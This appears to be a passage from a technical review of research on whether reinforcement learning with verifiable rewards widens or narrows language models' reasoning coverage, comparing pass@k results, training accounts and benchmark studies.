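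A list of problems that only the tuned model solves depends heavily on how many attempts the starting model gets. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that its model, trained by reinforcement learning, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failed to solve in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting checkpoint, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

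So the starting checkpoint could produce a correct answer to all four problems. But a model that solves a problem once in about 5,000 attempts has only around a 1% chance of solving it in 64, which for most purposes is a failure. Reinforcement learning made a very large practical difference on that problem, whether or not the ability was new.

### Whether the base model would write the same solutions

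Two models can solve the same problem by different methods. Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether the RLVR model's solutions were ones its base model might have written. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token))

where P is the probability that the model being tested gives to each token, given the problem and the text so far. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means that it gave the tokens a probability of one half on average (a geometric mean).

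Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, sampled 16 answers to each from both the 7B base model and its RLVR version, and calculated the base model's perplexity on both sets. Its perplexity on the RLVR answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, which means the base model assigned especially high probability to the RLVR model's text. They concluded that the RLVR model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model's distribution.

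That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The test covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over the whole answer, so it can hide one improbable but decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution would have low perplexity under the base model, yet the model would almost never write it. For these two problems, the test does rule out that RLVR taught the model a style of reasoning wholly foreign to its base.

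### Six algorithms and the sampling efficiency gap

To test whether the reversal was specific to GRPO, which most of the released mathematics models used, Yue and colleagues implemented six algorithms in the same software and trained Qwen2.5-7B with each: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. Most of them differ mainly in how they calculate the expected reward that each answer's reward is compared with. GRPO, for example, uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem, while ReMax uses the reward for the model's single most likely answer.

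To compare the six algorithms, Yue and colleagues defined the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the tuned model's pass@1. It measures how far the tuned model, with one attempt, falls below the base model's coverage, which they treat as a ceiling. On the Omni-MATH test, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1% and RLOO's pass@1 was 28.1%, giving RLOO the smallest gap of the six, 41.0 points. ReMax had the largest, at 45.3 points.

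Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that current algorithms are all similar and far from optimal. The base model's own gap was 58.9 points, so the six algorithms had closed roughly a quarter to a third of it. The gap also depends on the benchmark and on the choice of 256 attempts. On MATH500 it was 21 to 23 points, and a larger k could only have widened it.

The same scores do not consistently support the claim that base models win at large k. At k = 256, all six tuned models solved between one and six more of the 500 MATH500 problems than the base model did. On Omni-MATH, three of the six were ahead by less than a point. The GRPO scores here are from step 150, before most of the loss of coverage in the longer run. In these experiments, a moderate amount of RLVR greatly improved pass@1 and left pass@256 about the same, and a clear reversal came only with more training.

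Yue and colleagues also varied the training and sampling settings, including the temperature, a penalty for diverging from the starting model, and the number of attempts per problem in training. The base model still scored higher than the tuned model at large k.

### Distillation

Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models tuned from it: Oat-Zero, trained by RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Unlike other tuned models in the study, the distilled model had a pass@k well above the base model's along the whole curve.

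Further training therefore doesn't always cause a reversal. Yue and colleagues' explanation is that an RLVR model learns from its own attempts, so it can only reinforce what it already sometimes does, whereas a distilled model can learn reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. The result fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the comparison includes only one distilled model, and the RLVR and distilled models differed in training data as well as training method.

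### The conclusion Yue and colleagues drew

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". In their account, RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already reach, but often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They treat the base model's capacity as an upper bound, which distillation can raise.

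On the project page, however, they say they are not claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, and they allow that larger models and more training data might change the result. They also call RLVR useful in practice, because a user gets a right answer in far fewer attempts.

Their conference slides state the central finding more mildly, saying that at large k, RLVR models do not surpass their base models and that RLVR "rarely" expands what a model can solve. The slides also report that this held in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a model trained purely by RLVR that was close to the best reasoning models of mid-2025. A tie at large k would fit the slides' wording, whereas the original paper reported that base models consistently pulled ahead.

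## How training can lose problems the base model sometimes solved

### One training step

GRPO works on groups of answers to the same problem, often eight per group. It calculates each answer's advantage by taking its reward, which is 1 or 0, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

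If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no direct effect on the update. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are common early in training, when the model is weak, and all-correct groups become more common as it improves.

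A problem with solve rate w produces an all-wrong group with probability (1 − w)^G. For groups of eight:

| Solve rate w | Groups with no correct answer | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 40.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | 100.0% |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but more than nine in ten training groups for that problem will contain no correct attempt to reinforce.

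An all-wrong group does not by itself make the model lose a problem. Over 20 passes through the training data, the model makes 160 attempts at each problem. If its solve rate on a problem stayed at 1%, it would have an 80% chance of solving it at least once. For the model to lose such a problem, something must lower the solve rate before the first success.

### Zhou's account

Zhou argues that training on other problems lowers it. All problems share the same weights, so updates on easier problems make the model more committed to its usual approaches everywhere. A rare correct path can disappear before the model samples it often enough to reinforce it. Zhou sorts problems into four classes by the base model's solve rate:

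| Class | Base solve rate | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 60% | The model becomes more reliable |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | Regular successes guide the updates |
| Boundary | About 0.2% to 10% | The model may lose the correct path |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% | There is little coverage to lose |

The lower limit of the boundary class comes from requiring a pass@256 above 40%.

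Zhou then models a single problem. The base model's answers fall into a correct family, with total probability w, and an incorrect family, with probability 1 − w. If training could average over every possible answer, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the new solve rate would be

w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w)

where β is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. For any positive β, this is higher than w whenever w is between 0 and 1. At β = 5, a solve rate of 1% would become 60%. In this model, then, the losses come from learning from a few samples at a time.

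To represent that, Zhou assumes training ends with the model committed to one family. The model then always answers correctly if w is at least some threshold τ, and never does if w is lower. Pass@k therefore rises on problems above the threshold and falls on those below it, and k affects only the size of the change. This result follows from the assumed threshold, which Zhou doesn't derive from GRPO, so training experiments are needed to show whether models behave this way.

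### The anchoring test

Zhou tested the account by protecting problems that seemed at risk. For each training problem, Zhou sampled eight answers from the base model. Problems with at least one correct answer received ordinary GRPO updates. For the other problems, about 70% of the total, Zhou replaced the GRPO update with an anchoring penalty that kept the model's token probabilities close to the base model's. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without anchoring, using three random seeds for each. The table gives results on the Omni-MATH test, in percent, with standard deviations across seeds.

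| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 ± 0.9 | 68.3 ± 0.7 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.6 |

Anchoring improved both scores in every seed. Ordinary GRPO's pass@256 was less than a point below the base model's, so anchoring had little reversal to correct on this test.

This is weak evidence until someone replicates it, because the figures contain two oddities. Zhou's scores for the base model and the first GRPO seed match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both Omni-MATH and MATH500, although Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates and the matching scores come from step 150 of the earlier run. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems across all classes, and doesn't explain why the total is smaller than the count for one class.

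### How training on one problem affects another

Zhou's account requires interference between problems, which Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They sampled four answers to each training problem from the base model and found that the probability of the correct ones fell during RLVR. Each update also became more harmful as training went on. Across pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 dropped more when the probability of correct answers fell more.

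This is a correlation, and particular old answers can become less likely without lowering the solve rate, because the model may replace them with other correct answers. The Minerva benchmark is a more concrete case. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at the start, and RLVR moved the model towards it. The model also switched to ordinary language on Minerva, where code had been more accurate, and did worse on the problems it had solved with code.

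Interference matters especially on benchmarks, because the model gets no corrective signal from test problems it never trains on. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points on unseen Omni-MATH problems and by 2.9 points on the training problems. Occasional successes on the training problems may have limited the loss there, which would be consistent with Zhou's account, but this is only one run.

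### The overtraining account

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes this loss to updates from problems the model already solves. A problem with a solve rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on it can hardly improve that score. But the updates still concentrate probability on the paths the model already prefers, which can reduce coverage elsewhere. The paper calls this overtraining.

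The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems it solved at least seven-eighths of the time rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then repeated the training, each time updating only on problems the model had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that are all wrong, but the researchers used a different rule that gave every wrong answer a reward of −1. This lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers and leaves more for other answers, including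 correct ones the model has not sampled.

A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it. Even when its pass@256 on a problem is 99%, all eight attempts will be wrong 87% of the time. The improvement may therefore come from making rare solutions more common as well as from finding new ones.

The researchers also counted how many of 976 held-out problems the model gained or lost during ordinary RLVR. After 20 epochs, it had gained 38 that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, and lost 152 that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If a problem's solve rate hasn't changed and two sets of 256 attempts produce five successes in total, all five fall in a given set only about 3% of the time. Counting only problems where one model had at least five successes and the other had none leaves 3 gains and 32 losses.

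### Entropy, the KL penalty and larger groups

Less varied answers after training explain only part of why the tuned model's pass@k falls below the base model's. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, usually falls during RLVR. Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The tuned model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

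Adjusting the sampling temperature can't easily recover a solution that training has almost eliminated. Suppose the solution depends on one token whose odds against the model's preferred token are one in a million at a temperature of 1. At 0.9, the odds fall to about one in five million. At either temperature, the token is very unlikely to appear in a few hundred attempts.

Yue and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting checkpoint. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar to that of GRPO without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the usual penalty averages over the tuned model's own answers, so it barely counts answers that model has stopped producing. In Zhou's two-family model, completely removing a correct family that had a 1% probability adds only about 0.01 to the penalty, which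 is negligible beside a reward of 1 after it is multiplied by 0.001.

This explains why the penalty didn't protect coverage, but not why coverage was lower with the penalty than without it. The strength of the penalty may also matter. In a single run, Zhou used a coefficient of 0.035 on all problems and raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.3%, while pass@1 fell from 25.0% to 23.8%.

Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, which improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the tuned one. A limited improvement fits Zhou's account, since a problem with a 1% solve rate still gives no correct answer in 72.5% of groups of 32. But they trained this model for only 220 steps, and the shorter training may also have preserved coverage.

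### The two-stage account

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that coverage may shrink early in training and grow later. They analyse how an update changes the score a model assigns to each token. If advantages are measured relative to the expected reward, the average change in a token's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage. The scores of rare tokens therefore change slowly, even when those tokens lead to good answers.

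Their simplest example has three options: a common one with a good reward, a rare one with a better reward, and a common one with no reward. At first, the model mostly samples the two common options, so the good one gains probability, the unrewarded one loses it, and the rare one barely changes. Once the common good option dominates, the average reward is close to that option's reward. The rare option now has a clearly positive advantage when the model samples it, while the common good option has a slightly negative one. With enough training, probability moves to the rare option.

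The second stage requires the rare option to earn a higher reward, but plain RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward of 1. If both good options are correct, their advantages shrink to zero as the model stops making mistakes, and the rare one never becomes as likely as the common one. Yao and colleagues note that a weighting term in the algorithm can make the effective rewards unequal, but that gives no general reason to expect the rarer solution to overtake the common one.

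In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched or beat its base model at k = 256 on three mathematics contests after GRPO training, but fell from 100% to 90.6% on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. These scores are from the end of training, so they also don't show whether coverage first fell and then recovered.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Longer training can help tell the accounts apart, because the two-stage account predicts that coverage will eventually recover, whereas continued overtraining should reduce it further. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, a separate project from Zhou's, Zhou and Li (2026) tracked coverage during training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure both how many puzzles the model solved and how many different solutions it found. They trained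 Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 puzzles.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose and then shrank, the reverse of the order in the two-stage account. The early rise came partly from the model learning the required output format, which fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs followed. Coverage could still recover after more than 275 training steps. The final model had a higher pass@256 than the base model, so the loss appears only when the final model is compared with an earlier checkpoint.

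At step 50, the model solved 33 puzzles that it could no longer solve at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. It had not learned to solve any new ones. Raising the temperature to 1.0 restored little of the lost variety in its solutions.

Supplying the first number and operation of a solution helped much more. Zhou and Li identified 28 ways of starting a solution that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The later model could still complete solutions that it no longer started on its own, which supports the view, found in both Zhou's account and the overtraining account, that training can stop a model from reaching a correct solution without removing the skills needed to carry it out.

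Those two accounts treat problems with no successes in eight attempts differently. Zhou anchors the model on these problems and trains on the others, whereas the overtraining study found that training only on such problems improved coverage. The results don't directly contradict each other, because GRPO ignores groups in which every answer is wrong, while the overtraining study penalized every answer in them. Testing both treatments with the same model, data and reward rule would show whether it is better to anchor the model on these problems or train on them.

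Another remedy is to train on pass@k directly, as Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) do in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. A correct answer then counts most when the other attempts fail, but a group with no correct answers still provides no training signal.

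## Experiments in which the tuned model stays ahead or pulls ahead

### A lead on code that lasts to 1,024 attempts

In May 2025, a month after Yue and colleagues published their study, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *AceReason-Nemotron* that their tuned model's lead over its starting model did not shrink as the number of attempts grew. They trained the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO, mainly on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 competitive programming problems. To compare the two models, they drew 1,024 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench v6, a set of contest problems from February to May 2025. The tuned model led 44.1% to 34.1% at one attempt and stayed about 10 points ahead at every k up to 1,024.

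A gap that stays the same at every k suggests that the tuned model reaches any given solve-rate threshold, low or high, on an extra 10% of the problems. If tuning had pushed solve rates toward 0 and 1, the gap would have shrunk as k grew.

The code experiments by Yue and colleagues had the opposite result. One of their tuned models, DeepCoder, also started from a model distilled from R1, so the starting checkpoint alone can't explain the difference. The tests used to assign rewards might explain it. Chen and colleagues found incorrect programs that passed all the tests in DeepCoder's training set. When they mixed unfiltered problems from such sources into their own training, accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through the run. Tests that reject correct programs also did harm, and the researchers suspect that these teach a model to discard correct algorithms. However,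 both experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that bad tests reduce coverage.

The comparison measures what reinforcement learning added to a distilled model. It has no curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the pretrained model underneath both.

### Answers a model can hit by chance

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to a stronger starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 2.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, the tuned model led that checkpoint by 16.4 points at one attempt, 8.3 at eight and 1.2 at 128. On LiveCodeBench v6, it led by 8.3 points at one attempt and still by 5 at 128.

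Liu and colleagues attribute the vanishing lead on AIME to its small range of answers. A model guessing at random among the whole numbers below 1,000 would hit the right one within 128 attempts 12% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, whereas lucky guesses are far less likely on coding problems.

Blind guessing is too weak to explain the whole change. Suppose the lead came entirely from problems that the tuned model always solves and the starting checkpoint can only guess. The checkpoint would have to guess right about 1.6% of the time, 16 times the blind rate, for the lead to fall from 8.3 points to 1.2. A model that had narrowed the answer to about 60 candidates could reach that rate. Rare but sound solutions would produce the same curve, so the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the catching up was luck. The remaining lead of 1.2 points is about a third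 of a problem on a 30-problem exam.

### Long training, and benchmarks with little room at the top

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), also at Nvidia, argue in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning widens coverage if it runs long enough. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty to keep the model from drifting too fast, but periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. This let the model move far from its starting checkpoint in stages.

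ProRL reports that the tuned model beat its starting checkpoint over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the checkpoint failed every attempt. Gains tended to be larger where the checkpoint was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where the checkpoint was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell.

The base model was already so strong on those benchmarks that they left little room to show a gain. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, it solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so a tuned model could gain at most 3.8 points but could lose many more. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built to remove this ceiling.

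They began with 53,682 problems from two public training sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept problems with whole-number answers, removed multiple-choice questions and those that depended on pictures, and discarded any that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved within 16 attempts. From a random sample of the rest, they kept only problems on which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the listed answer, because a wrong answer key would make any problem look impossible. They then gave 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each problem. At least one model failed 181 of the problems, and all 11 models they classed as base models failed 41. That "base" group includes two distilled models because researchers often start reinforcement learning from them.

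The problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5, which labelled them for difficulty, gave them a median of 4 out of 10.

For each tuned model, the score is the share of problems it solves within 1,024 attempts among those that its starting checkpoint failed.

| Starting checkpoint | Tuned model | Training | Failed by the start | Solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
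| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

ProRL's long training therefore made few of these problems solvable, and the extra training for version 2 added two more. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues think its higher sampling temperature and its controls against falling entropy may be the reason. The distilled models did far better than Skywork-OR1, but they started from different checkpoints and used different training data.

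Even the small gains may come partly from how the researchers selected the problems. If a model solves a problem on 0.05% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, but a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 1,024 attempts. An unchanged model would therefore score above zero on its own list of failures, by an amount that depends on how many problems have solve rates in this range. The fair comparison for ProRL's 9 and 11 problems is a second run of the starting checkpoint. The score also counts only gains, so a model could solve 11 new problems on this list and lose 50 elsewhere without the loss affecting its score.

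### Reinforcement learning before and after fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether the loss of coverage comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the usual practice of applying it after supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved intermediate checkpoints. They then applied GRPO to each checkpoint, either directly or after fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem. The main tests used GSM8K, the school word problems, with k up to 32.

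Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed fine-tuning, whereas it raised both when applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the direct method raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it roughly matched fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning refined solutions the model had already seen for the same questions during fine-tuning. Whether the two-stage method widened or narrowed coverage depends on the baseline. The final model had wider coverage than the pretrained checkpoint but narrower coverage than the fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning raised pass@32 by far more than reinforcement learning then lowered it.

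Direct reinforcement learning did less well in other settings. On the harder MATH problems, it stayed behind the two-stage method. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did not close the gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining narrowed it. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did. Results from the earliest checkpoints also depended on the random seed, and the main curves show the seeds that worked. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, runs with two different seeds had nearly identical training rewards, but one improved substantially on the test while the other barely improved pass@1 and lowered pass@32.

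In mathematics, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, and the tuned models fell behind their base models at large k, so earlier fine-tuning can't be the only cause. Their Qwen base models already solved most test problems within 256 attempts, so they had more coverage to lose than a small model early in pretraining. Many of their crossovers also came at more than 32 attempts, a range Bansal and colleagues did not test.

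### A few worked solutions at the edge of ability

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, which is the usual result on a model's hardest problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems usable with a small amount of outside help. They ran three rounds of the following procedure:

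1. Sample the current model up to 256 times on each training problem and record how many attempts it needs for its first success.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems that the model either solves only after more than 32 attempts or fails to solve at all, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
3. Run GRPO on a selected range of difficulty, keeping enough solvable problems for the model to receive some reward.

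They applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of them already tuned, and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting checkpoints. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its effect on individual pairs of model and benchmark ranged from −18.2 to +24.4 points. Of the 15 pairs, pass@256 rose in seven, fell in six and did not change in two.

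The starting checkpoints failed 538 problems in total, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 they had solved before. Chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so a difference this large is good evidence of wider measured coverage.

This experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because its main comparison is between the starting checkpoint, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, which can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of GRPO. There are few of these solutions, but distillation can widen coverage, and they were for the problems where the model most needed help.

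Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solved 15.2% of MATH500 with one attempt. DeepSeek reported 92.8% for the older and smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with up to 32,768 tokens allowed per answer, a figure Chen and colleagues cite. A tight token limit could produce the low score by cutting off long answers, and training might then raise pass@256 partly by teaching the model to finish sooner. The pass@1 results also need caution, because the paper's main results list the trained Qwen2.5-7B at 63.9% on MATH500, but its full curve shows 46.1% at one attempt and 63.9% at two.

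### Agents with two budgets

An agent that searches for information can be given more attempts or more steps within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction. In the paper's experiments, one round is one search.

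Extra attempts cannot replace searches, because a model that cannot search can only answer from memory. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. On 100 such questions, the starting model solved 3 within 64 attempts when it could not search. With one search allowed, it solved 31% on a single attempt and 67 questions within 64 attempts. The 64-attempt figure rose to 76 with two searches and 77 with five. Most of the questions therefore didn't strictly need a chain of searches, perhaps because each came with a collection of only ten paragraphs.

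Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already a tuned model, and trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 questions. With five searches allowed, the usual reversal ran backwards on the chained questions:

| k | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.335 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 0.541 | 0.489 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.641 |
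| 64 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.730 |

Someone who compared only pass@1 would have concluded that reinforcement learning had slightly damaged the agent. The result was more ordinary on questions that needed two independent searches, where the trained agent led at both one attempt (0.278 to 0.186) and 64 attempts (0.86 to 0.82).

The four-point lead on chained questions comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier scored 0.78, only one question above the starting model. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent failed, and failed only one that the fine-tuned agent solved. A split at least this uneven would occur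 by chance about 2% of the time.

### Where these studies differ from the crossover studies

The table lists these studies alongside the longer training run by Yue and colleagues. The last column is the tuned model's score at the largest k minus that of its starting checkpoint.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Task | Length of training | Largest k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Pretrained, 7B | Olympiad mathematics | 450 steps | 256 | −5.2 points |
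| Chen and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron | Distilled, 7B | Contest programming | Several stages, the first over 1,000 steps | 1,024 | About +10 points |
| Liu and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | Distilled, 7B | AIME 2025; contest programming | Several stages, the first over 1,000 steps | 128 | +1.2; +5 points |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct method | Partly pretrained, 1B | School mathematics | 10 passes through the data | 32 | Positive |
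| Cai and colleagues | Five models, 7B to 8B | Contest mathematics | Three rounds, with teacher solutions | 256 | +9.8 points on average |
| Zhai and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 7B | Chained searches | 1,000 steps | 64 | +4 points |

Length of training alone doesn't predict whether a tuned model keeps its lead. In the run by Yue and colleagues, more steps meant less coverage, while the AceReason-Nemotron models trained for longer and kept their lead on code. But in later stages of the mathematics training, the AceReason-Nemotron team removed any problem that the model had solved more than 6 times in 16. Cai and colleagues likewise moved several of their models towards harder problems. The AceReason-Nemotron team also made only one update per batch of answers, because making two or four had caused entropy to collapse within about 100 steps. Using harder problems and making fewer updates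 both fit the overtraining account, in which repeated updates on problems a model already solves cause much of the loss of coverage. No one has trained the same model with and without this filtering and compared coverage at 1,024 attempts.

Each positive result can rule out a crossover only up to the largest k tested. A tuned model that leads at 32 or 64 attempts could still be caught at 200, where some of the mathematics curves met. The first AceReason-Nemotron comparison is the only one that tracks a lead up to 1,024 attempts on a task where lucky answers are unlikely. It is therefore the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can widen measured coverage, but because it starts from a distilled model, it does not show how the tuned model compares with its pretrained base.

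## What one success in many attempts shows about ability

From the finding that base models solve more problems within hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues drew a conclusion about ability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can solve a problem if at least one of its many attempts is correct.
2. With many attempts each, the base model solves more problems than the tuned model, including nearly all of those that the tuned model solves.
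3. So tuning added no ability, and it removed some.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They reply that the base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical today.

The second step holds for many pairs of models in mathematics but fails for some others, such as the AceReason-Nemotron pair on code. Totals can also hide newly solved problems. Zhai and colleagues account for this by defining capability as expanded if training makes at least one previously unsolved problem solvable, even if the model becomes less accurate on others.

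There are more basic reasons to doubt the first step. A model can reach the right answer by luck, and one success in a thousand attempts may be too rare to call an ability. An attempt can also fail just because the model ran out of tokens.

### Lucky answers

A mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer, so Yue and colleagues looked for lucky guesses by reading solutions themselves. They read every solution that reached the right answer on problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that were easy to guess by repeatedly asking the base model for answers without any reasoning and dropping the problems it occasionally got right. This left 18 of the 30 problems.

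| Rarely solved problems | Base model: share with a sound solution | Tuned model: share with a sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model solved a seventh AIME problem, but Yue and colleagues left it out because its solution skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was sound.

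This is good evidence that rare successes on school mathematics are mostly real. The AIME count is too small to support a firm conclusion, since 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true share from about 44% to 97%. The check also covers each model's own rare successes without singling out the problems that only the base model solved, which are the ones that make the curves cross. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar inspection of randomly sampled outputs, in which valid reasoning supported most correct answers.

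Readers can also disagree about whether a solution is sound. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct. One, for a problem about residents who own up to four kinds of item, uses the right formula after several false starts, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. Whether a reader accepts this solution depends on how strict they are.

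Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers explain the crossover. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer is right and the chain of thought is sound. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one three times.

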